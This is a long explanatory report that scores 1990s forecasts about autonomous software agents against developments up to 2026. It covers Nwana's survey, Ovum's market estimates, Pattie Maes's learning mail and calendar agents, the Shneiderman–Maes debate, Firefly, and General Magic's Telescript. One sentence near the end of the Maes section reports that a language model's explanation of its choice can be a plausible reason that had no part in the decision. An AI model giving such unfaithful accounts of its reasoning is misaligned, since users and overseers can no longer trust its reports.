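# How well did 1990s predictions about autonomous software agents hold up?

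## What was forecast in the 1990s, and how a forecast is scored

A software agent is a program that carries out a task for a person without step-by-step commands. In the 1990s, researchers, software companies and journalists expected agents to become common within a few years. They predicted that agents would sort mail, book flights, search shops, haggle over prices and eventually do business with one another, and that people would have to decide who pays when an agent makes a bad deal. Some of this had happened by December 2026, often through a technology that the forecasts did not describe. Judging the forecasts requires definitions and a scoring method, because the verdict on each depends on what was predicted, by when, and for what reason.

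### What counted as an agent

Researchers never agreed on a definition of "agent". In *Software Agents*, a survey from the laboratories of the British telephone company BT, Nwana (1996) saw no chance of consensus and instead required a program to have at least two of three attributes: autonomy, learning and cooperation. Nwana thought no program yet combined all three well enough to be called "smart". Jennings and Wooldridge, in *Applying Agent Technology*, required autonomy, social ability, timely response to changes, and initiative, but used the word more loosely in practice. Their examples range from TipWizard, a feature of Microsoft's Excel 5 that gave users advice, to industrial systems with thousands of lines of code.

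Most of the forecasts concerned four kinds of agent.

- An interface agent watches a user at work and learns to take over routine steps. A calendar agent, for instance, picks up from past behaviour that its user avoids meetings on Friday afternoons, and schedules accordingly.
- An information agent finds and collates material from many sources. The Internet Softbot, a prototype by Oren Etzioni and Daniel Weld, could take a request for all of one author's technical reports that the user did not yet have, work out which were missing, and fetch them.
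- A mobile agent is a running program that moves from one computer to another, carrying its code and its state. In an example that Nwana borrowed from the writer Peter Wayner, a program of about two kilobytes travels to the airlines' reservation computers, searches there for a morning flight from Baltimore to Austin that avoids a change at Chicago O'Hare, and returns with a schedule.
- A trading agent buys or sells for its owner, as on Kasbah, an experimental web marketplace at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

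The categories of agent overlapped. Nwana classed Kasbah as an interface agent, and admitted that many interface agents had become information agents once their makers applied them to the web.

In 2026, the term "AI agent" nearly always refers to a language-model agent, a software agent in which a large language model makes the decisions. The model is a neural network that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a text, including instructions. A surrounding program gives it the user's request in ordinary language and a list of tools, such as a web browser, a calendar or a way to run code. The model outputs the name of a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out that step and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces the next step. This repeats until the task ends or the agent reaches a limit. A 1990s agent usually needed hand-written rules or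 a method for learning one user's habits in one application, whereas a single language model can handle many tasks and work from web pages written for people.

### The wave of 1994

Nwana traces the idea of an agent back to the 1970s, but the press began covering it around 1994. *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, a 1999 retrospective by Nwana and Ndumu, dates the fashion to that year and notes that it coincided with the explosion of the web. Communications of the ACM (1994), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, published a set of articles on intelligent agents in July. These included a conversation with Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and a paper by Pattie Maes of MIT on agents that reduce "work and information overload". General Magic, a Californian company, was promoting Telescript, a language for writing mobile agents. Ovum,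 a British market research firm, published a report called *Intelligent agents: the new revolution in software*. Meanwhile, the web was growing so fast that some kind of automatic help seemed unavoidable. Nicholas Negroponte, the head of MIT's Media Lab, told an audience at BT that the web was doubling every fifty days, a figure Nwana thought too high.

Business writers were also enthusiastic about agents. *Make way for intelligent agents*, in strategy+business, described programs that could "magically sort through mountains of data". In BusinessWeek in 1995, Amy Cortese pictured an agent that would search the net for the best deal on a thirty-year mortgage and order the application form. Elon University's database of early internet predictions includes the passage.

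Researchers tended to be more guarded. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) open *Intelligent Agents* with a scene in which a digital assistant sees that a conference has accepted its owner's paper and, without being asked, looks up the cheapest and most convenient ways to get there. But they decline to claim that such systems are imminent. Nwana did offer some dates, predicting basic mail filters and calendar agents in the short term, "some restricted buying and selling on our behalf" within three to five years, and agents with rich negotiating skills after more than seven.

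Some people were doubtful from the start. In 1994 Steve Steinberg put intelligent agents on the "Hype List" in Wired magazine, in an item that Elon University has preserved. He found the idea of an agent that takes away tedious work "incredibly seductive" and therefore dangerous to promote. He pointed to the 1980s, when database companies advertised "natural-language interfaces", customers expected too much of them, and the label became "the kiss of death". He thought selling a product as an intelligent agent risked far greater disappointment.

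Bob Balaban, a systems architect at Lotus, saw no need for software that guesses a user's wishes. Nwana quotes him as saying, "I know exactly what I want". Donald Norman, writing in the same issue of the ACM's magazine as Maes, expected the main difficulties to be social; Nwana replied that the technical ones were severe too. Three years after Norman's article, Millier (1997), an Intel engineer, still called much of the excitement "pure hype" in the tutorial *Software Agents* and compared it to the excitement about AI in the 1980s. Nwana advised colleagues to drop the adjective "intelligent" because it raised expectations that nobody could meet.

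### A sample of forecasts and its gaps

The Elon database is the handiest source for such statements. According to Elon University, it holds more than 4,000 predictions about the internet, made by about a thousand people between 1990 and 1995. The compilers spent a month listing 200 "Internet personalities", then eight months searching for those names in books, periodicals, newspaper databases and search engines. They kept any predictions they found, including those by people not on the list. The predictions came from nearly 500 publications. Pew Research Center, a partner in the project, hoped the database would help researchers assess how the internet had evolved.

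The collection is an incomplete source for scoring forecasts about agents. It ends on 31 December 1995, before Kasbah and Nwana's survey. Bill Gates and Negroponte, who both wrote books of predictions, are overrepresented. The search also started from a list of known names, which favours people who were still known when it began. The network engineer Bradner (2006) noticed that the collection included none of his own many predictions.

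Elon University's *Understanding Search Fields in the Early ’90s Predictions Database* explains that each statement is filed under only one topic, so a forecast about agents that shop may be under "Shopping" or "E-commerce" rather than the subtopic for intelligent agents and AI. Many of the quotations also went through a reporter and an editor before they reached the database. More seriously, each entry records when somebody made a prediction but has no field for when it was supposed to come true. Even the recorded date can be imprecise. The Steinberg entry gives 1 January 1994, but the archive address recorded with it is for the July issue of Wired (2.07).

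The compilers did not judge the accuracy of the predictions because they thought it was too soon to judge most of them. Enough time has now passed to judge most of the agent forecasts.

### Three claims, four verdicts

A single sentence from the 1990s often contains several forecasts. Nwana, for example, wrote that agents like those on Kasbah might in future make middlemen or brokers redundant. For that to happen, programs must be able to negotiate a sale (capability), many people must let programs do it for them (adoption), and brokers must lose their trade as a result (consequences). These three claims need separate scores because the earlier ones can come true without the later ones.

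This report also records each claim's date and its mechanism, meaning the forecaster's explanation of how the outcome would come about. The mechanism in Nwana's sentence is direct bargaining between programs. If brokers lost their business because customers could look up prices themselves on a website, the predicted outcome would have occurred without that bargaining.

Each claim then gets one of four verdicts. It *held* if the result arrived roughly on time and by roughly the stated route. It was *late* if the route was about right but the result came much later than forecast, which is a timing error. A result that comes much too early is also a timing error, though this is rarer in this field. The verdict is *another route* if the result came about through a different mechanism, which is a mechanism error. The claim was *wrong* if the result had not come about by December 2026 or if the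 opposite had happened. A wrong forecast is also a mechanism error if its causal reasoning was at fault, but showing this takes evidence about why the result failed to happen.

Many of the predicted results arrived late and through a different mechanism from the one forecast. We score these forecasts on the mechanism and record the delay in the notes, because someone who had invested in the stated technology would have lost the money however long they waited.

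Forecasts without a deadline are difficult to score because they can hardly fail on timing. In The Economist in 1994, David Bennahum suggested that "in the long term" the most intriguing relationships might be those between agents and agents, a passage that Elon University also keeps. His forecast would hold whether agents began dealing with one another in 1999 or in 2040, and until they did, one could always reply that the long term was not over. Nwana's "more than seven years" has the same defect, though less obviously, because it sets an earliest date but no latest one. A scorer can leave the timing blank, or can take a deadline from something the forecaster did, such as announcing a product's launch date, and say openly that it is borrowed.

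Hindsight is harder to correct for. A reader in 2026 knows what an AI agent looks like and can easily read that knowledge into a vague sentence from 1994, making it seem prophetic. It helps to ask what the writer's own examples suggest would have counted as success at the time. Cortese used the mortgage agent to illustrate what Telescript could do, so a language-model agent that compares mortgages today delivers the result with different technology.

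The choice of quotations also distorts the record. Elon University has collections headed "Brief, Biting Predictions" and "Edgy-Incisive Predictions", and anyone looking for a good quotation favors striking lines too. People repeat bold claims that came true or turned out absurd, and forget the cautious ones, which in this field came largely from the researchers. Scoring well-known quotations is therefore a poor way to estimate how accurate people were in the 1990s, though it can still show which kinds of mistake they made.

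Skeptical forecasts should be scored too. Steinberg gave a clear mechanism for his warning, inflated expectations, but no date. AgentLink's *Agent Technology*, a 2003 roadmap from a European research network, calls the enthusiasm of the late 1990s "excessive and somewhat misleading", which suggests that his warning held for that decade. The precedent he relied on is weaker now, because people normally give agents their tasks in plain language.

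### A worked case: the agent market in 2000

Ovum's revenue forecast is a claim about adoption that specifies a sum and a year. Nwana gives it as $476 million for 1995 and at least $3.9 billion by 2000, an eightfold rise, or about 52% a year. His figures come from a 1995 seminar presentation by Christine Guilfoyle, who helped write Ovum's reports on agents. Nwana thought such predictions "perhaps overly optimistic" and expected agents to enter everyday products gradually. Other papers of the time attribute different numbers to Ovum, which makes the forecast harder to score.

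| Where the Ovum figures appear | Starting value | Forecast for 2000 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nwana | $476 million (1995) | at least $3.9 billion | US and Europe |
| Jennings and Wooldridge | $37 million (1994); $239 million (1995 or 1996) | $2.6 billion | worldwide in the text, US and Europe in the chart |
| *Intelligent Agents* | none | $3.5 billion | worldwide |

A spread from $2.6 billion to $3.9 billion is unsurprising in a six-year forecast. The difference in starting values is more worrying, because these were estimates of a market that already existed. Ovum's estimates for 1995 are $476 million and $239 million, and the gap is even wider if the smaller figure is for 1996, as one chart label indicates. Ovum may have widened its category between the two estimates.

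The expected role of agents also changed. The earlier chart divides agent revenue among seven kinds of product, including messaging, network management and information retrieval. An entry in a news list at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC (1997)) shows that by 1997 Ovum was selling a $2,220 report that predicted agents would be a catalyst for commerce on the web. In The Irish Times' *Better get yourself an agent*, Nicholas Kushmerick, an agent researcher in Dublin, cites a later Ovum forecast of $4.7 billion in 2006. If agent sales had reached $3.9 billion in 2000 and kept growing at 52% a year, they would have been near $49 billion by 2006. Ovum had therefore cut its expectations by about 90%, if both forecasts covered the same category.

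To judge the forecast, somebody has to decide which products count as agent software before adding up their sales in 2000. Michael Genesereth and Steven Ketchpel, writing in that period, called a program an agent only if it communicated correctly in an agent communication language, a standard set of message types meant to let agents from different makers interpret each other's messages. AgentLink reported that deployed systems around 2000 typically used in-house protocols, so by this strict test the market was close to zero. The Dutch trade paper Computable, reporting on one of Ovum's later studies, listed mobility among the four basic features of agent software. Requiring mobility would exclude nearly everything on sale, and Nwana had expressly denied that an agent must be mobile.

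A loose definition has the opposite effect. If TipWizard is an agent, part of the price of every copy of Excel is agent revenue, and nobody can say how much. Nwana had already heard vendors call disk compressors "compression agents" and operating systems "system agents." If operating systems count as agents, the forecast was far too low. Kushmerick conceded that there was "no hard distinction" between agents and other programs.

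Agent products could also drop out of the count because they succeeded. Firefly, which sold personalised web services, and Autonomy, a British maker of information management software, both began as agent companies, but by 2003 neither called itself one. AgentLink attributes this to agent techniques becoming an ordinary part of computing, "an enabler rather than a sales argument". Later market studies do not support the forecast. McKellar, in *Artificial intelligence*, reports one that valued the world AI market at $11.9 billion in 2002 and treated agents as one of five technologies within it, but he gives no separate figure for agents.

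So the forecast was wrong on a strict definition and right by a wide margin on the loosest one. The most natural reading probably counts only sales of products that people bought because they wanted an agent, and on that reading the forecast was more likely wrong than right. Techdirt's *Return of the Intelligent Agents* observed in June 2000 that most agents were limited to comparison shopping, and that not many people found even this useful. But that is one observer's impression of adoption, and the $3.9 billion figure itself remains unscored.

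Market researchers still have this problem. In *Not 007, But a New Kind of AI Agent*, the investment bank TD Securities estimated 2025 spending on agentic AI software at $3.4 billion, while MarketsandMarkets, which sells market reports, valued the market for AI agents that year at $7.84 billion. TD Securities expects spending to reach $51.5 billion by 2028. The consultancy Deloitte averaged other estimates to get $35 billion for 2030. The two values for 2025 differ by a slightly larger ratio than Ovum's two values for 1995.

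## Assistants that learn by watching their user

Pattie Maes's forecasts are easier to judge than Ovum's revenue figure because she explained how her agents would work and built prototypes of them. In her 1994 article for the ACM's magazine, she proposed that an interface agent start with very little knowledge and learn its job by watching one person use a mail program or a calendar. *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on the article, lists the two problems she wanted to solve, which were how an agent gets the knowledge it needs to help (competence) and how its user comes to feel comfortable delegating to it (trust).

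*Learning Interface Agents* (Maes and Kozierok, 1993) criticized the two existing ways of building such agents. One was to have users write the rules themselves, as some mail programs did for sorting messages, but users had to notice when a rule would help, write it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. The other was to have specialists give the agent knowledge about a program and its users. This took an enormous amount of work, little of which could be reused for the next program, and the knowledge didn't change when a user's habits did. An agent that learns by watching its user avoids these problems, but only if users repeat many of their actions and different users repeat different ones. Without repetition the agent has nothing to learn, and if everyone repeats the same steps, a programmer might as well build them in.

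### From past cases to a decision

The agent stores each situation with what the user did in it. A situation is a list of features that the programmers chose. For a mail message, these include the sender, the recipients, keywords in the subject line and whether the user has replied.

When a new message arrives, the agent calculates its distance from every stored message as a weighted sum of the differences between their features. It derives the weights from the user's own record, so if the sender's name has usually determined the folder, the sender gets a large weight. The agent then takes the closest cases, five in the prototypes. A case at distance d adds 1/d to the score of its action, so closer cases count for more, and the agent predicts the action with the highest score.

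A separate formula gives the agent's confidence in that prediction:

confidence = (1 − (d₁ / n₁) ÷ (d₂ / n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂) / N

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest case with the predicted action, and n₁ is the number of cases with that action within a maximum distance. The values d₂ and n₂ are the same quantities for cases with any other action, and N is the number of cases consulted. The part in brackets rises as cases with the predicted action become nearer and more numerous relative to the others. The final fraction falls when few past cases resemble the new one. A negative result counts as zero.

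The user sets two thresholds for this number. Above the "tell-me" threshold the agent suggests the action, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acts without asking and adds the action to a report the user can inspect. Each type of action has its own pair of thresholds, so a cautious user can require more confidence for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a message.

Suppose that a message arrives from a conference mailing list, that the maximum distance is 12, and that the user has set the thresholds for filing at 0.5 and 0.9. The five closest past messages are these (all the numbers are invented):

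| Past message | Distance | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | filed it under "Conference" |
| B | 3 | filed it under "Conference" |
| C | 4 | left it in the inbox |
| D | 6 | filed it under "Conference" |
| E | 20 | filed it under "Conference" |

Filing scores 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/20 = 1.05, and leaving the message in the inbox scores 1/4 = 0.25, so the agent predicts filing. Message E is too distant to count towards confidence, which leaves three cases for filing and one against. The confidence is (1 − (2/3) ÷ (4/1)) × 4/5, or about 0.67. The agent therefore suggests the folder and waits for the user to respond. If the user agrees, the agent adds the message to its stored cases.

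After several more such messages, four of the five closest cases might be filings, the nearest at distance 1, and the fifth an exception at distance 4. All five are within the maximum distance, so confidence is (1 − (1/4) ÷ (4/1)) × 5/5, or about 0.94, and the agent files the message by itself.

The user could also correct a wrong action, or train the agent on a made-up case by creating a message with only the sender filled in and dragging it to a folder. The 1994 article added advice from other users' agents. Maes explained in *Intelligent Software* the following year that an agent faced with an unfamiliar message might learn from these other agents that people read personal mail before mailing lists. The prototype deleted its oldest cases once its memory was full, to keep up with changing habits.

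Maes and Kozierok expected this slow start to help users trust the agent, because they would have time to learn how it made decisions. The agent could also justify a suggestion by showing the earlier messages it was based on. A small cartoon face in the corner of the screen showed whether the agent was watching, unsure or working.

### What the prototypes showed

The fullest published results are for scheduling meetings. In *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, Kozierok and Maes (1992) invented a research group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, and wrote several months of invitations with everybody's replies. Seven agents then predicted the replies from 32 features of each meeting and the user's calendar. The graphs omit each agent's first five predictions, which were essentially random. After that, mistakes became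 much rarer. Confidence began to rise for correct predictions and stayed low for wrong ones, as the two thresholds require.

The agents also arranged two meetings of the whole group. Each agent rated the free slots by predicting how its user would respond to an invitation, and the system weighted each person's ratings by the importance the other participants assigned to them. Everyone could accept both times, although the second was inconvenient for two people. A manual check found no slot that would have suited everybody better.

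This test favored the agents because the researchers had generated each imaginary person's replies from preferences they assigned, so the agents were certain to find regularities. Maes and Kozierok expected real people to be less consistent and the agents to take longer to learn from them. Their mail agent learned to sort messages into the user's folders and to mark those that needed an answer, but they gave no error rates for it and had not yet begun trials with real users.

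Users trained news agents with examples of articles they liked and disliked. Maes also described a system that combined the best-rated agents to breed new ones, and reported that each generation matched the user's interests better. A fourth prototype recommended books and music by finding people with similar tastes.

None of these results measured whether an agent saved its user time. Tom Mitchell's group at Carnegie Mellon University, which built a rival calendar assistant called CAP, wrote in 1994 that nobody had yet shown a significant reduction in workload. Nwana and Ndumu quoted that remark in 1999 and considered the question still open.

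### What Maes predicted

In a 1995 Wired interview, part of which Elon University has archived, Maes called agents "the only solution" to the complexity of the online world and said that better interfaces would not be enough. She was right that people would need help with the volume of information. But for more than two decades most of them got that help from search engines, spam filters and recommendations, and only the recommendations resemble what she had in mind.

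According to Elon University, she also suspected that her mail agent would become a product "in the next two years", or by 1997. Four years after the interview, Nwana and Ndumu wrote that nobody had proved the underlying idea even in a demonstration, so her forecast was wrong about the date.

Her other statements from 1995, also collected by Elon University, were more cautious. She said agents would always make mistakes, as human helpers do, and would have to earn trust gradually. The forecast about mistakes has held, though it was a safe one to make. She also thought people would ask who is responsible when an agent buys something its owner does not want.

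Maes believed that "we may never achieve" the grander aim of artificial intelligence, agents that have common sense and understand why people do things. She doubted it because specialists had hand-coded the knowledge for many narrow fields but had never managed to cover the general knowledge an agent needs. She thought it was too early to judge Cyc, the one big project still trying. Her doubts about hand-coding were sound, but her conclusion was wrong, because language models have since learned a working stock of common sense from text, without anybody writing it down as rules.

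*Intelligent Software* went further than the interview. It predicted that people would speak and gesture to their agents instead of using a keyboard and mouse, and that the agents would appear as "living" characters with animated faces. Useful agents would reproduce and useless ones would die out, in an electronic ecosystem spread across the networks of the next century. Almost anyone would have the kind of support staff that only a privileged few had in 1995. Language-model assistants now provide that support to a considerable extent, but the ecosystem has not developed. Companies still improve their agents by training new models and rewriting the software around them.

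### Shneiderman and Lanier object

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, wanted users to do the work themselves with better tools. In 1982 he had coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, see the effect immediately and can reverse every step. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two debates they held that year.

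Shneiderman's FilmFinder showed 1,500 films as dots, arranged by year and popularity. Moving a slider for length or choosing a category removed dots, and the titles appeared once fewer than 25 films were left. Another of his examples plotted 4,700 young offenders by age and by how long they had waited for a decision. Some odd lines in the plot turned out to be groups of people arrested in drug raids on the same day. Shneiderman did not see how anybody could program an agent to anticipate every pattern the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

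His deeper concern was responsibility. He argued that people can answer for what a program does only if they can predict it, and that pilots and nuclear plant operators switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they cannot foresee. He thought that human-like characters deceived users and took away their sense of accomplishment. He also asked researchers to test their systems on real people doing real tasks, which was fair given how Maes's group had tested the meeting agent.

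Maes answered that agents would complement good interfaces, and that people don't want to do some tasks themselves, however good the interface is. She said she would not repair her own car even if it had a perfect interface for fixing the engine. She was content to lose control over details if the job got done. She said Shneiderman studied professionals with well-organised data, whereas she was concerned with untrained people using a web that nobody could lay out on one screen.

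When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, she replied that she had chosen tasks in which errors do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. That is a better defense of the prototypes than of her forecasts, which included agents with the authority to make purchases.

Shneiderman and Maes moved closer together. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on adaptive methods that work out of sight beneath a predictable interface. Maes agreed that the most successful agents so far were almost invisible, moving away from the animated characters of 1995.

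Shneiderman noted that the commercial programs for querying databases in ordinary English had disappeared, and he did not expect social, human-like interfaces to be the future of computing. His forecast looked right for about 25 years, but it proved wrong after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and conversation in ordinary language became a normal way to use a computer.

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his work on virtual reality, called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" in *Agents of Alienation*. In *My Problem with Agents*, he feared that agents would seem practical but make the whole web ugly and stupid, as he thought commercials had done to television.

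Maes took one of his objections to be that agents make their users dumb, and she partly agreed. In an interview with Edge, an online magazine, she said that people had lost their skill at mental arithmetic because of pocket calculators. She did not mind losing some skills, such as remembering to check the milk, but she did not want an agent to choose all of somebody's news, because the selection would narrow over time. She proposed an agent that highlights promising articles and leaves the rest of the newspaper in place.

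### Learning from many people instead of one

The systems that reached the public relied mostly on users' ratings instead of watching what they did. In 1994 Maes's group released HOMR, a music service on the web, and in October 1995 she and her students launched a company site, later known as Firefly, on the same principle. Johnson's *Intelligent Agent. How Pattie Maes almost invented social media* describes how it worked. A visitor rated musicians from 1 to 7. The program found other people whose ratings correlated with the visitor's, and recommended musicians those people liked and the visitor had not yet rated. Maes called this collaborative filtering. It requires no knowledge of music, because the recommendations come from other listeners' ratings.

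Nwana and Ndumu used the term "strong hypothesis" for the original promise of an agent that watches the user work in a spreadsheet or an operating system, learns shortcuts and suggests better ways of working. They thought it presumed a solution to the unsolved problem of building a good automatic tutor. They said researchers had quietly replaced it with a "weak hypothesis", in which a program starts from a profile of the user's interests and makes recommendations on the web.

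They also thought the strong version faced a dilemma, because modelling the user is hardly worth the effort to automate a simple task, while automating a complicated one requires the agent to understand both the user and the task deeply.

The charge is only partly fair. Maes's 1994 article already included the entertainment agent, so the weak version was there from the start. Agents also continued to watch their users. In the debate with Shneiderman, Maes described Letizia, which followed a person's browsing and looked ahead for interesting links, and the Remembrance Agent, which worked inside a text editor and brought up earlier messages from the same correspondent. But Nwana and Ndumu were right about where the successes were, and the dilemma they described was real for any agent that had to learn everything from one person.

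Microsoft bought Firefly in 1998, largely for its technology for managing user identities, and the site closed in 1999. Johnson regards the recommendation systems of Amazon, Netflix and Spotify as its descendants. If these count as agents, the forecast that agents would help people choose held up well. They fit Maes's definition, since they are personalised, take the initiative and adapt to the user. But few people who watch a film that Netflix suggests would say they had delegated a task. Shneiderman had earlier searched Firefly's website for agents, and the only mention he found was of the company's former name, Agents, Inc.

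Maes was less accurate about who would control the data. She told Edge that users would own their personal profiles and decide which sites could see them, under a standard that Firefly and Netscape had proposed and Microsoft had joined. When the interviewer asked whether this expectation was naive, she said no. Johnson describes how social networks instead made their money from advertising targeted with detailed personal data, and he quotes Maes looking back on her group as "a little bit naive". Lanier's comparison with commercials was more accurate than it may have seemed at the time, although he was warning about agents, and the advertisements came with the recommendations.

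Microsoft's Office Assistant, best known as an animated paper clip, brought a form of interface agent to a mass audience in Office 97. Maes described it to Edge as a simple assistant that monitors the user and offers help based on typical sequences of actions. It therefore relied on knowledge about users in general and hardly at all on one person's habits. Nwana and Ndumu found it annoying most of the time and doubted that people needed such agents. Microsoft switched it off by default in 2001 and left it out of Office 2007.

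Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz (1999) looked for ways to combine agents with direct manipulation, and warned against using complex reasoning to patch a fundamentally poor design.

Voice assistants came next, with Apple's Siri in 2011 and Amazon's Alexa in 2014. They revived the idea of an agent that users talk to, but programmers had to define most of what the assistants could do, and other requests usually failed. In 1997 Shneiderman expected speech to remain useful mainly when people's hands or eyes are busy, and Maes largely agreed. That prediction fits the typical uses of these assistants, such as setting a timer while cooking or choosing music in a car, better than Maes's 1995 forecast that speech and gesture would replace the keyboard and mouse.

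### The requests of 1999

Nwana and Ndumu listed requests that a really useful information agent should be able to handle, several of them borrowed from other writers, and said that virtually no such agent existed. The table compares these requests with what a language-model agent could do by 2026, given access to the user's accounts.

| Request in 1999 | Can a user delegate it in 2026? | What it still depends on |
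|---|---|---|
| Report on six competitors' latest financial results, spending at most £400 on access | Yes, apart from some of the buying | A means of payment, and publishers that sell to programs |
| Gather material from the web about golf | Yes | Nothing further |
| Show only the past two days' mail about the pension plan | Yes | Access to the mailbox |
| Summarise Bob's messages and present them in a free 15 minutes | Yes, with some setting up | Access to the calendar, and a timer that starts the agent |
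| Find the date of a lunch with John in February | Yes, if there is a written trace | A calendar entry or a message |
| Send a draft to a group and say when everyone has read it | Sending yes, the rest only partly | Read receipts or a log of who opened the file |
| Order each new paper on agents for the user's library | Finding yes, ordering with permission | Authority to spend money |
| Keep the user informed about the Iraq crisis | Yes | A schedule |

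Most of this became available in consumer products during 2025. In January OpenAI added scheduled tasks to ChatGPT, which cover the standing request for news. Its "deep research" feature, released in February, searches the web for many minutes and writes a report with references. In July OpenAI launched an agent that operates its own browser and can read a connected mailbox and calendar. One of its example tasks was to analyse three competitors and present the results in slides, which is close to the first request in the table. The user still has to check the figures in such a report, as Maes's remark about accuracy would suggest.

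The remaining gaps have little to do with intelligence. An agent cannot tell whether a colleague has read a draft if no system records it. Nwana and Ndumu also mention a request, from a 1998 conference talk, to find the home telephone number of IBM's chief executive. An assistant today might well refuse on privacy grounds.

Almost all of these requests are one-off commands in plain English, so Maes's method, which learns from repetition, would have been little use for them. In 1999 an agent would have had to translate each request into a query language and then extract the answers from web pages designed for human readers, among other obstacles. Language models can interpret both the request and the pages because they have trained on text by a vast number of people. Collaborative filtering had already let software learn from thousands of users instead of one, and pretraining drew on far more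 people. The verdict on Maes's main forecast is therefore *another route*. She foresaw the need and much of the assistant's role, but expected the assistant to gain its ability by watching its user.

Assistants still learn by watching their users, but this now plays a smaller role. ChatGPT can use saved notes and earlier conversations to better match a user's preferences, but it can draft a letter for a new user without either.

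Language-model assistants also departed from Maes's plan for building trust. She and Kozierok had advised against giving people an agent that is sophisticated and autonomous from the start, but these assistants are highly capable on the first day. Users now limit them mainly through permissions. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, can ask before each command or let the user approve a whole class of commands in advance. These permissions resemble the older agents' separate "do-it" threshold for each type of action, but they lack a confidence figure that the user can compare with the agent's past record. A language model's explanation of its choice is also weaker evidence than the older agent's list of similar cases, because the model can produce a plausible reason that had no part in the decision.

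## Telescript and programs that travel between computers

Maes's assistants stayed on their user's computer, but General Magic designed Telescript for agents that would travel between computers. The user would describe a task on a handheld device, send an agent out over a telephone line or radio link, and switch the device off while the agent worked on other people's computers. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) explains the design and the "electronic marketplace" that General Magic hoped to build with it, a public network where buyers' and sellers' programs would meet. Jim White, who helped lead the team that created Telescript, acknowledged that the marketplace did not exist yet.

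### Places, tickets and permits

A Telescript network consists of places. Each place offers a service to visiting agents, such as selling theatre tickets. A resident agent usually provides the service. Every computer that hosts places must run a Telescript engine, the program that carries out the agents' instructions.

To move, an agent executes the instruction "go" with a ticket, which specifies the destination and conditions such as a deadline. The engine packs the agent's code and its state, meaning the data it has gathered and the point it has reached in its program, and sends them to the engine at the destination. The agent continues there with its next instruction. It can execute "meet" to contact another agent in the same place, and if that agent accepts, each can call the other's procedures.

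Each agent represents a person or organization, called its authority, and can neither hide nor falsify who that is. When an agent enters a region, which is a group of places run by one operator, the engine checks the agent's authority so that a shop can bill the right person or organization.

A permit can forbid an agent to use certain instructions, such as those that create more agents, and it can cap the agent's lifetime in seconds, its size in bytes and the amount of computation it uses. The engine blocks a forbidden instruction but destroys an agent that exceeds a cap. The user, the place and the region can each issue a permit, and the agent may do only what all three allow. Any agents it creates must share its allowance. *Info on Telescript*, a note from a 1994 mailing list, explains that otherwise an agent could copy itself until the computer crashed. The note also mentions "Teleclicks",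 units that a place could charge its visitors. Permits could therefore cap what an agent spent on the network's own resources, but White describes no cap on what it charged to its owner's credit card.

White's sample program shows how an agent might manage the time and computation its permit allows. A shopping agent goes to a warehouse and waits until a product falls to the price its owner has set. It uses at most 90% of its allowance, keeping the rest for the return trip. The warehouse cuts all its prices by 5% on the first of each month. If the product starts at $100 and the owner will pay $85, the agent has to wait for the fourth cut, which brings the price to about $81. Its permit must therefore last more than three months.

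### Looking for a camera

In one of White's scenes from the future, John has decided to buy a Canon EOS A2 and wants to know which shop is cheapest. There are 25 camera shops within about 20 miles, too many for him to phone. He enters the model and the area into a shopping application, which creates an agent with his authority.

The agent goes first to a directory place, where it gets a list of camera shops and keeps the ones in John's area. It then visits each shop's place, meets the resident agent, gives the make and model, and gets a price. It keeps a shop's details only if the price is among the three lowest so far, so it doesn't grow much along the way. After the last shop it returns to John's device, delivers its report and terminates. Within 15 minutes John has the names, addresses and telephone numbers of three shops, and a shop in San Jose is $70 cheaper than his local one.

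John's agent only collects prices, but the agents in the other scenes spend money. Mary's agent picks a romantic comedy every Friday, orders the film and a pizza, and charges both to her Visa card. Chris's agent books a flight to Boston and creates a second agent, which waits at the airline's place until the day of his return and then checks every hour for delays. The airline may charge Chris for the second agent's "room and board".

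### The case for moving the program

White's technical argument for agents was that they reduce the number of messages computers exchange. Most networked programs used remote procedure calls, in which one computer sends another a request to perform an operation and waits for the reply. Suppose a file server can list files and delete a file by name, and a user wants to delete everything more than two months old. With remote procedure calls, deleting n files takes 2(n + 1) messages, or 202 messages for 100 files. An agent that carries the two-month rule to the server needs only one trip, however many files there are.

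Agents can also reduce the amount of data sent. Suppose a shop has 1,000 listings of 2 kB each, a buyer wants the best three, and an agent that can choose them is 10 kB. The table shows how long the data would take to cross the buyer's connection, ignoring delays and processing time. The slowest speed is that of the radio modem in the Motorola Envoy, a handheld computer that ran General Magic's software, as described in IEEE Spectrum's *In 1989, General Magic Saw the Future of Smartphones*.

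| What crosses the buyer's connection | 4.8 kbit/s radio | 14.4 kbit/s modem | 100 Mbit/s line |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 listings | 56 minutes | 18.5 minutes | 0.16 seconds |
| The agent, one way | 17 seconds | 6 seconds | less than 0.001 seconds |
| The agent out, then back with three listings | 43 seconds | 14 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| A 200-byte query out, then three listings back | 10 seconds | 3.4 seconds | 0.0005 seconds |

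With a modem, sending the agent is much faster than downloading everything, but on a fast line nobody would notice the difference. The last row shows a more serious problem for White's argument, because it would have applied in 1996 too. If the shop's server can filter its own listings, a short query is faster than the agent at every speed, and the shop doesn't have to run a stranger's program.

White answered that a server offers only the operations its owner chose to provide, whereas agents let users add their own. He pointed out that nobody could persuade a commercial online service such as America Online to install a customer's software on its servers. With agents, a new application would require only "a buying decision on the part of an individual user". He called this the strategic advantage, and it is the better of his two arguments. However, a shop would still have to decide to install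 an engine and admit agents. The web also removed much of the barrier, because a developer could set up a server without asking America Online.

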